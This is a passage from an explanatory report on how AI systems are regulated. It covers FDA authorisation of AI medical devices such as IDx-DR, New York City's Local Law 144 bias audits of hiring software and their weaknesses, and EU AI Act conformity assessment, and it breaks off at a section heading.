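|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device in purpose, technology and tested performance | 877 |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That the device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
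| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | That the device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 2 |

The other two devices were exempt from 510(k) review. In the EU, notified bodies carry out premarket reviews of medical devices, and the AI Act builds on their procedures.

Suppose a company has a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. To get 510(k) clearance, the company names a similar program already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own program does the same job about as well. It can often show this with a retrospective study, which runs the program on old X-rays whose diagnoses doctors already know. The 510(k) route does not require a prospective study, which enrols patients first and then runs the program on them, and which costs more and takes longer.

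### IDx-DR, the first AI to diagnose without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, so patients need regular screening. IDx-DR, made by a company in Iowa, lets primary care clinics do this screening without a clinician having to interpret the images. Staff photograph the patient's retinas with a specific camera model and upload the pictures. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the result is a recommendation to see an eye specialist; otherwise, it is a recommendation to rescreen in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

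No similar device existed to serve as a predicate, so the company applied through the De Novo route in January 2018. The FDA gave the device breakthrough status, which speeds up review, and authorised it in April.

The evidence came from a prospective trial of about 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, which compared the software's results with the gold-standard diagnosis. The targets, fixed in advance, were a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) above 85% and a specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears) above 82.5%. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and Lavin reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The software could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

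Specificity was well above its target, but the sensitivity result was less certain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 diabetic patients, of whom 200 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would also refer 74 of the 800 patients without the disease, so about 70% of the patients it referred would have the disease. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had it, that share would fall to about 51% at the same rates. As with COMPAS, the share of positive results that are correct depends on the base rate.

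The authorisation established that IDx-DR could detect one disease, in one kind of clinic and with one camera, well enough to meet targets set beforehand. Because the trial's targets covered only detection, the authorisation did not establish that fewer patients would lose their sight, which also depends on whether patients see a specialist and get treatment. A negative result does not rule out other eye diseases.

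The decision also created a new class of device, "retinal diagnostic software", and let later products use IDx-DR as a predicate. In June 2021 the FDA cleared an updated version without new clinical data, and the company referred back to the 2018 trial, according to FDA records republished by the consultancy Innolitics (2021). For another version, cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on data from the old trial and got 87.7% and 90.1% (Innolitics, 2022). Reusing old data is cheaper than running a new trial but is a weaker test, since a company can tune its software, even unintentionally, to data it already knows.

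AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx-DR, got its 510(k) clearance in November 2022 with a clinical study of 531 people. It scored 93.0% for sensitivity against a target of 82%, and 91.4% for specificity against a target of 87% (Innolitics, 2022). A 510(k) clearance can therefore involve a substantial trial. There was no single threshold even for devices of the same class that do the same job. AEYE-DS had a lower sensitivity target than IDx-DR and a higher specificity target.

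### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's rules assume that a device stays largely the same after authorisation. A maker that changes its device significantly normally has to apply again, so the rules suit a hip implant better than an AI model that the maker could retrain every few months.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a solution called the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024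 and reissued it in August 2025.

Suppose the maker of a retinal program plans to retrain it each year on new photographs from the same camera. Under the plan, the maker will test each version on 1,000 photographs not used for training and release it only if sensitivity is above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. A version with 89% sensitivity and 91% specificity is within the plan, so the maker can release it at once. A version with 83% sensitivity fails the test, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. A version that also detects glaucoma is outside the plan whatever it scores, because the FDA has never reviewed the program for that purpose, and the maker would have to submit a new application.

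These plans move some of the checking from the regulator to the company. The FDA reviews the test procedure once, and the company then applies it to its own updates. The quality of those checks therefore depends a good deal on how precisely the plan defines its tests and thresholds.

### How good is the evidence?

Windecker and colleagues searched the FDA's public summaries of the 903 devices for clinical studies and found one reported for 505 devices (56%). Another 218 devices (24%) had no such study, according to their summaries, and the summaries for the rest had no information either way. Only 53 of the 505 studies were described as prospective, 12 of them randomised, although half of the summaries did not give the design. Results by sex were available for 29% of the studies and by age for 23%. Without such results, outsiders cannot check for the kind of gap that Gender Shades found.

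*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, looking for trials of the devices in the US government's public registry. It could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. Thirty of these trials were prospective, nine reported any analysis by subgroup, and three reported results by race or ethnicity. Three had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

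Both studies probably undercount. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial the summaries did not cite. The public summaries leave out much of what makers submit, so the FDA may have seen better evidence than outsiders can. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the public evidence.

Recalls, which include corrections as well as withdrawals from sale, are another way to judge the reviews. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 devices (6.3%), some of them several times, in 182 recall events. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported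 clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weakens that last finding. It covers the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied, of which makers had recalled 43. Before adjustment, the pattern was similar, with recalls of 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. But makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of pure software, a difference for which Lee and colleagues had not adjusted. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other features, they estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty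 ranges overlapped widely, so although missing evidence may well make recalls more likely, these data cannot show by how much.

Recall rates are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because makers recall a device only after somebody notices a problem. If a program misses tumours and the hospital does not track its accuracy, the program may never be recalled.

### Are the lighter routes too light?

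The case for 510(k) clearance is that the effort of review should match the risk of the device. Many radiology programs help a doctor who still looks at the image and can catch the program's mistakes before they affect treatment. Old images are a reasonable test of whether software can find a tumour, and the results arrive in weeks. Requiring a new trial for every product and update would keep useful tools from patients and favour large companies that can afford the trials. Recalls have so far been uncommon. The Congressional Research Service reports that some of those involved consider the FDA's existing powers sufficient. The FDA has also considered exempting several types of radiology AI from premarket notification.

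Critics reply that similarity is a poor substitute for evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that if the first product in a chain of predicates had little clinical testing, that gap passes down the chain, because the second product can rely on the first and the third on the second. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. Software that finds tumours accurately in old images may also do little for patients if doctors ignore it or trust it too much. Companies have little reason to study whether patients benefit, because insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they do.

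Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective studies or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Expiring clearances would address much of the industry's concern about delay, since products could go on sale early, but the FDA would have to be willing to remove products that hospitals had come to rely on. Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform after they go on sale.

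### Generative AI

As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images, but it had authorised products built on the same kind of large, general model. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes one that got 510(k) clearance that month. It detects and locates abnormalities but does not write anything. Several generative products have breakthrough status, which does not permit their sale. One is software from Harrison.ai that drafts radiology reports. The company announced its status in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

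IDx-DR returns one of two results, so a trial can count how often each is right. A program that writes reports or talks to patients can produce far more outputs than anyone could test, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how to review such devices. The FDA emphasizes on its web page for the paper that it is not guidance and does not change policy.

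In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) summarises the main ideas. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a laboratory result would be low risk, and one that changes a patient's insulin dose on its own would be high risk. Testing would follow the way doctors qualify. The software would first take benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or cases, as a medical student sits exams. The maker would then confirm its performance under clinical conditions, for example by running it alongside normal care without letting it affect patients.

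The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She points out that the paper does not explain how a maker should define acceptable performance when the outputs vary. Without that definition, there is no standard for judging the results of benchmarks or monitoring.

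Many device makers will build their products on a frontier developer's model, whose workings they cannot see. The FDA suggests that the developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model, which device makers could then cite in their applications. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. A voluntary file would give the FDA more information than it has now, but much less than the audit of the underlying model that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for.

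The paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging a device's risk by its independence and potential for harm, but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Covington's lawyers noted that the paper does not connect its risk levels to the existing Classes I to III or say how much evidence each level would need. They expect formal policy could take months or years.

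Some generative products already reach patients without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from this requirement while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. The FDA does not currently review general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for mental health support.

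## 2021 to 2026: New York City makes bias audits of hiring software compulsory

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. It bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Unlike the FDA, which judges whether the evidence for a medical device is good enough, the city does not review audits before an employer uses the software, and it has set no standard that the results must meet.

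The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still writing the detailed rules. It published two drafts, took comments on both, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limited that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

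Suppose an employer combines the score from a CV-ranking program with an interview and a written test. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally.

This definition was the most disputed issue while the department wrote the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments from the last round. Software companies had lobbied for a narrower definition. Civil society groups wanted the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the department kept the test.

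The law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, and fully remote jobs attached to one. It protects people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so an employer doesn't need an audit to use software that searches for potential candidates. The duties fall on the deployers (employers and employment agencies), not on the software's developers. The city has authority over employers within its borders but little over a software company in another state. A software company may still commission an audit and offer it to its customers.

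### Who audits, and what the employer must publish

An auditor is independent if it was not involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and has no employment relationship with, or financial interest in, the employer or the software company. The client can still pay for the audit. The department does not approve auditors, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), so the scheme has no equivalent to the accreditation of certifiers.

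The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. The voluntary pymetrics audit of 2020 had left out the combinations. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability.

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may pool records from several employers, even if the employers hired for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", for which the department has set no requirements. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex, for example from a name.

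The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results in the jobs section of its website, along with the number of applicants in each group and the number left out of the calculations because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days beforehand. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

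The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Employers can be penalized for using a tool without an audit or for failing to publish the results or give notice, but not for a bad result. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing that fact and giving the notices. In one of the department's examples of a complete audit, a hypothetical "culture fit" score puts Asian women above the median a third as often as the highest-scoring groups. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles complaints under the city's law.

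According to Groves and colleagues, the law was meant to work through publicity instead of a pass mark. The reasoning was that job seekers would know what software they were dealing with, and employers and software companies would adopt fairer tools to protect their reputations.

### How the audit measures bias

Some tools sort applicants into those who advance and those who do not. For these the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group:

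Selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied

Other tools give each applicant a score. Here the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates a scoring rate:

Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group who received a score

In both cases the auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

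Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.8.

That 0.8 is also the threshold in the four-fifths rule, the federal rule of thumb that pymetrics applied to its models. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact but does not prove illegal discrimination, and a higher ratio does not rule it out. Employers and software companies have still long aimed for at least 0.8, because a lower ratio makes an investigation or a lawsuit more likely.

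### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, 20 people of unknown sex applied and 10 of them advanced. The published ratio is still 0.8, but the true ratio depends on the sex of those 20 people.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
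| Published audit, unknowns left out | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| The 10 selected unknowns are men, the other 10 women | 60 of 110 (54.5%) | 40 of 110 (36.4%) | 0.67 |
| The 10 selected unknowns are women, the other 10 men | 50 of 110 (45.5%) | 50 of 110 (45.5%) | 1.00 |

The same published figure is therefore compatible with equal treatment and with a clear breach of the four-fifths rule.

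For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. They found 116, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race was unknown, and in several audits these people far outnumbered everybody else.

Gerchick and colleagues tested how far the results could move by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). They divided both limits by the published rate of the most-selected group. For the women in the example, the limits are 40/120 and 60/120, which again give ratios of 0.67 and 1.

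On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead spread them across the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a large share of results for which readers cannot tell whether the ratio is above or below 0.8.

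### Why the median can hide a difference

The scoring rate can also hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose a program scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only applicants with more than 80 points, and 30 men and 10 women score that high, the selection rates are 30% and 10%, and the women's ratio is 0.33. The published ratio doesn't show this difference because the men's scores are more spread out, with more at the top and the bottom, and the scoring rate measures only the share of applicants above the median.

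Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, found milder cases in real data. They work at Holistic AI, which later became one of the most common auditors under the law. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, and its cutoff of 50 points out of 100. For candidates of two or more races, one model had an impact ratio of 0.85 with the median score as the cutoff and 0.75 with the company's own cutoff.

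Filippi and colleagues checked each model by sex and by race, making 20 comparisons in all. In four, the two methods disagreed about whether any group's ratio fell below 0.8. Three of these had a ratio below 0.8 at the cutoff but not at the median. The fourth had one only at the median.

An auditor who knows the cutoff can calculate selection rates there. If the cutoff varies or is unknown, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cutoffs, or reporting the share of cutoffs at which it is at least 0.8. The department had already changed its method once. Its first draft compared groups' average scores, which hid even more of the differences between groups than the median does in the examples that Filippi and colleagues tested.

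### Few employers publish, and nobody knows how many should

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

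An employer can lawfully have no published audit, so these figures do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from a lawful absence, because they do not know whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit may be acting lawfully because it does not use any such tool, or because it gives the tool's score no more weight than an interview, which takes the tool outside the law's definition. It may instead be breaking the law because it has not heard of it, is still looking for an auditor while it uses the tool, or has decided to keep a bad result to itself. The students may also have missed a page containing an audit, and a website search would miss notices that an employer lawfully sent by email or post.

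When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Nobody outside the companies could check the answers, because the law gives job seekers no way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had removed its report from its website before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

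A law that relies on publicity has the least influence on employers with bad audit results, because withholding a bad audit can be rational. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for failing to comply at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit gives the plaintiffs evidence.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and later sample, and their results look much worse. In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit that covers every group has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations), so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. All the low ratios came from comparing races, or combinations of race and sex, rather than men and women overall. Some of the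 groups were so small that a handful of applicants could change a ratio substantially.

The auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. It cannot exceed 1 by definition, because the denominator is the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Those auditors had compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate, often because they disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison. The choice of comparison group can determine whether a tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If three groups have selection rates of 50%, 40% and 32%, the third group's ratio is 0.64 against the first and 0.8 against the second.

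About three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another every group had the same selection rate in the data.

Audits that use historical data can be hard to interpret when they pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The rules allow this if each employer has contributed data. But a job seeker reading JetBlue's audit cannot tell how many of the applicants had applied to JetBlue, or whether JetBlue sets a higher cutoff than the other employers. The pymetrics records discussed earlier show that a combined ratio can be acceptable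 even when the ratios for particular jobs are low.

Basic information was often missing as well. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires this date. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that continues to use a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

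Some summaries were optimistic despite these problems. One auditor gave a "pass" on various standards to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a fail. A software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", which an impact ratio cannot establish even when the data are complete.

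### The auditors' side

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. The auditors had little trouble with the calculations but struggled to get the data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software company often holds the records and has no obligation to hand them over. Several auditors faced non-disclosure agreements or had to press reluctant software companies for data. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the US population is. Some auditors inferred race and sex from names, although the rules prohibit this.

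The auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One pointed out that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's firm, Eticas, built software to automate these audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also lists data reliability among the difficulties they met.

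The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some advised clients on reducing bias in the tools they audited. Others thought auditors who give advice end up judging their own work, and two pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A few employers had used another department of the same company as their auditor, which appears to conflict with the rule against an employment relationship.

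Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but thought it worked badly. Some saw benefits that can't be measured by counting published reports. The audit gave one auditor's clients their first single document describing their AI system, and staff began to discuss how the company used it. Another auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

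### Enforcement up to late 2026

The department relied on complaints to find violations. But an applicant who sees neither a notice nor an audit has no reason to suspect a tool was involved, so will rarely complain. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, two years after enforcement began, they knew of no enforcement action.

The State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement record from July 2023 to June 2025 and published his findings in December 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential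 problems at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

No hearing has tested these 17 potential violations. They are still more informative than the low number of published audits, because two bodies reviewed the same material and one missed most of what the other found.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could help most, because an inspector cannot tell from a website how much weight an employer gives to a score.

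The department has since become larger and more aggressive. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money and staff. The department also has a new research and analytics division for data-heavy investigations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

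The rules themselves appear to be the same as in 2023. In late August 2026 the department's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment. The council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). Better enforcement can catch employers that ignore the law, but the definition would still exempt some employers, and a low impact ratio would still not be a violation. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. That would end much of the uncertainty about who has complied, provided the law also defined more clearly which tools it covers.

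### Colorado and California choose other methods

Other US jurisdictions have regulated automated decisions without requiring an independent bias audit like New York's. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026. Employers there must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

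Colorado's first rules against algorithmic bias applied to insurers. They took effect in November 2023 and, as Groves and colleagues note, do not require independent audits. A broader Colorado law, passed in 2024, covered hiring and other important decisions. As passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to assess the impact of their own systems. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June, to leave time for changes.

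California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions, including hiring decisions. The state approved them on 22 September 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). Businesses will have to assess the risks themselves, give notice before they use such a system and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Rejected applicants will be able to ask how the software was involved in the decision, which Local Law 144 does not provide for. Employers will not have to publish a table of selection rates on their websites.

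## 2021 to 2024: the EU applies product-safety law to AI

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before New York passed Local Law 144. The member states and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The Act puts most of the work on the provider, who has to show that a high-risk system meets its requirements before selling it or putting it into use in the EU, whereas New York made employers responsible for getting an audit.

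The Commission based the Act on the New Legislative Framework, which many EU product laws, on goods from toys to lifts, have followed since 2008. Under this framework, legislators write general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the maker shows that the product complies, in some cases to a notified body. The maker then puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice of this framework to early Commission papers, in which the Commission aimed to spare makers of products containing AI a second, separate assessment.

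### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* gives two routes to high-risk status. The first covers products that the EU already regulates. Annex I of the Act lists 20 product laws, according to the German regulator's page *High-risk AI systems* (Bundesnetzagentur). An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

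The second route depends on what people use the system for. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the listed uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in water or electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, detecting cheating in tests |
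| Employment | Filtering job applications, monitoring workers' performance |
| Essential services | Credit scoring, deciding eligibility for benefits, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Estimating the risk that someone will reoffend, as COMPAS does |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote |

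The 2021 proposal classed every listed use as high-risk. During the negotiations, legislators added an exemption for systems that have a limited role and pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a human assessment. A system can never qualify if it profiles people, which means automatically processing their data to evaluate personal aspects such as their performance at work. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons before sale, register the system, and show the reasons to authorities that ask.

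The European Commission's *Employment* page applies these rules to hiring, using examples from draft guidelines. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Software that sorts information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, as is software that schedules interviews. A program that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. In New York, an employer can avoid the audit required by Local Law 144 by giving a program's score no more weight than an interview. The Commission's draft examples include no such exception. They also cover software that searches the web for potential candidates, which the New York law does not.

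### What the provider has to show

The requirements are the same for both kinds of high-risk system. In the recitals of the version published by the Council of the European Union, legislators explain what they expect. For the provider of a CV-ranking program, the requirements mean roughly the following:

- Risk management has to continue for as long as the program exists. The provider must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, such as an employer using a program designed for warehouse jobs to rank nurses.
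- The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider should watch for feedback loops, in which an employer hires the people the program favours and the provider then retrains the program on those hires.
- Technical documentation must describe how the program works and how the provider developed and tested it, and the program must keep automatic logs.
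- Employers must receive instructions that tell them what the program can and cannot do.
- Human oversight must be possible, so a recruiter has to be able to understand the program's limits and disregard its ranking.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be adequate for the purpose.

The provider also needs a plan for monitoring the program after sale and a quality management system, which covers how it designs, tests and corrects its products.

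These requirements contain almost no numbers. The trial of IDx-DR had fixed numerical targets, but the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. None of the high-risk requirements apply yet, because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

### A CV-ranking program: the provider assesses itself

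Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. In seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, the provider does it alone, by a procedure called internal control. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* describes the procedure in only a few sentences. The provider of the CV-ranking program checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the program meets each requirement. It then checks that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

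Suppose the documentation includes a bias test in which the women's selection rate is 0.78 times the men's. In New York an independent auditor would calculate that ratio, and an employer using the program would have to publish it. Under internal control the provider decides whether 0.78 complies with the Act, and does not have to publish its test report. But the New York auditor has to check only such ratios, while the EU provider must also examine data quality, logs, oversight and security.

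According to the Act's recitals, legislators initially limited outside assessment in favour of self-assessment because professional certifiers knew a lot about product safety, while the listed uses mostly involve other kinds of risk. Under *Article 43*, the European Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a new law. It must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

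### Face recognition: sometimes a notified body

Biometrics is the one listed area where the provider may need outside approval. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page show which face recognition systems count as high-risk. Software that compares faces from a stadium's CCTV with a database of offenders after an incident is high-risk. A camera at the entrance that checks visitors who step up to it against a list of banned fans is not high-risk, because those visitors take an active part. Face recognition that unlocks a phone is not high-risk either.

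Software that only infers a customer's gender is also outside the biometric category, because EU data protection law does not class gender as sensitive data. If the draft stands, a company could sell the kind of product Gender Shades tested without any conformity assessment, unless it was intended for another listed use.

The provider of the stadium software can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or follows common specifications. The Commission can write these specifications when suitable standards are missing. The provider must go to a notified body if there are no standards or specifications, or if it has applied only part of a standard. It can pick any notified body, unless the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. A public market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already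 on sale, does the review for those customers.

The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* requires a notified body to assess the provider's quality management system and examine the technical documentation for the particular AI system. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and must give reasons for asking.

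If the stadium software conforms, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for a listed use. If it does not, the notified body refuses and gives detailed reasons. A provider whose training data did not meet the requirements must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically. It can also visit the premises where the provider develops the system and test the system again.

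### A safety component in a machine: the product's own procedure

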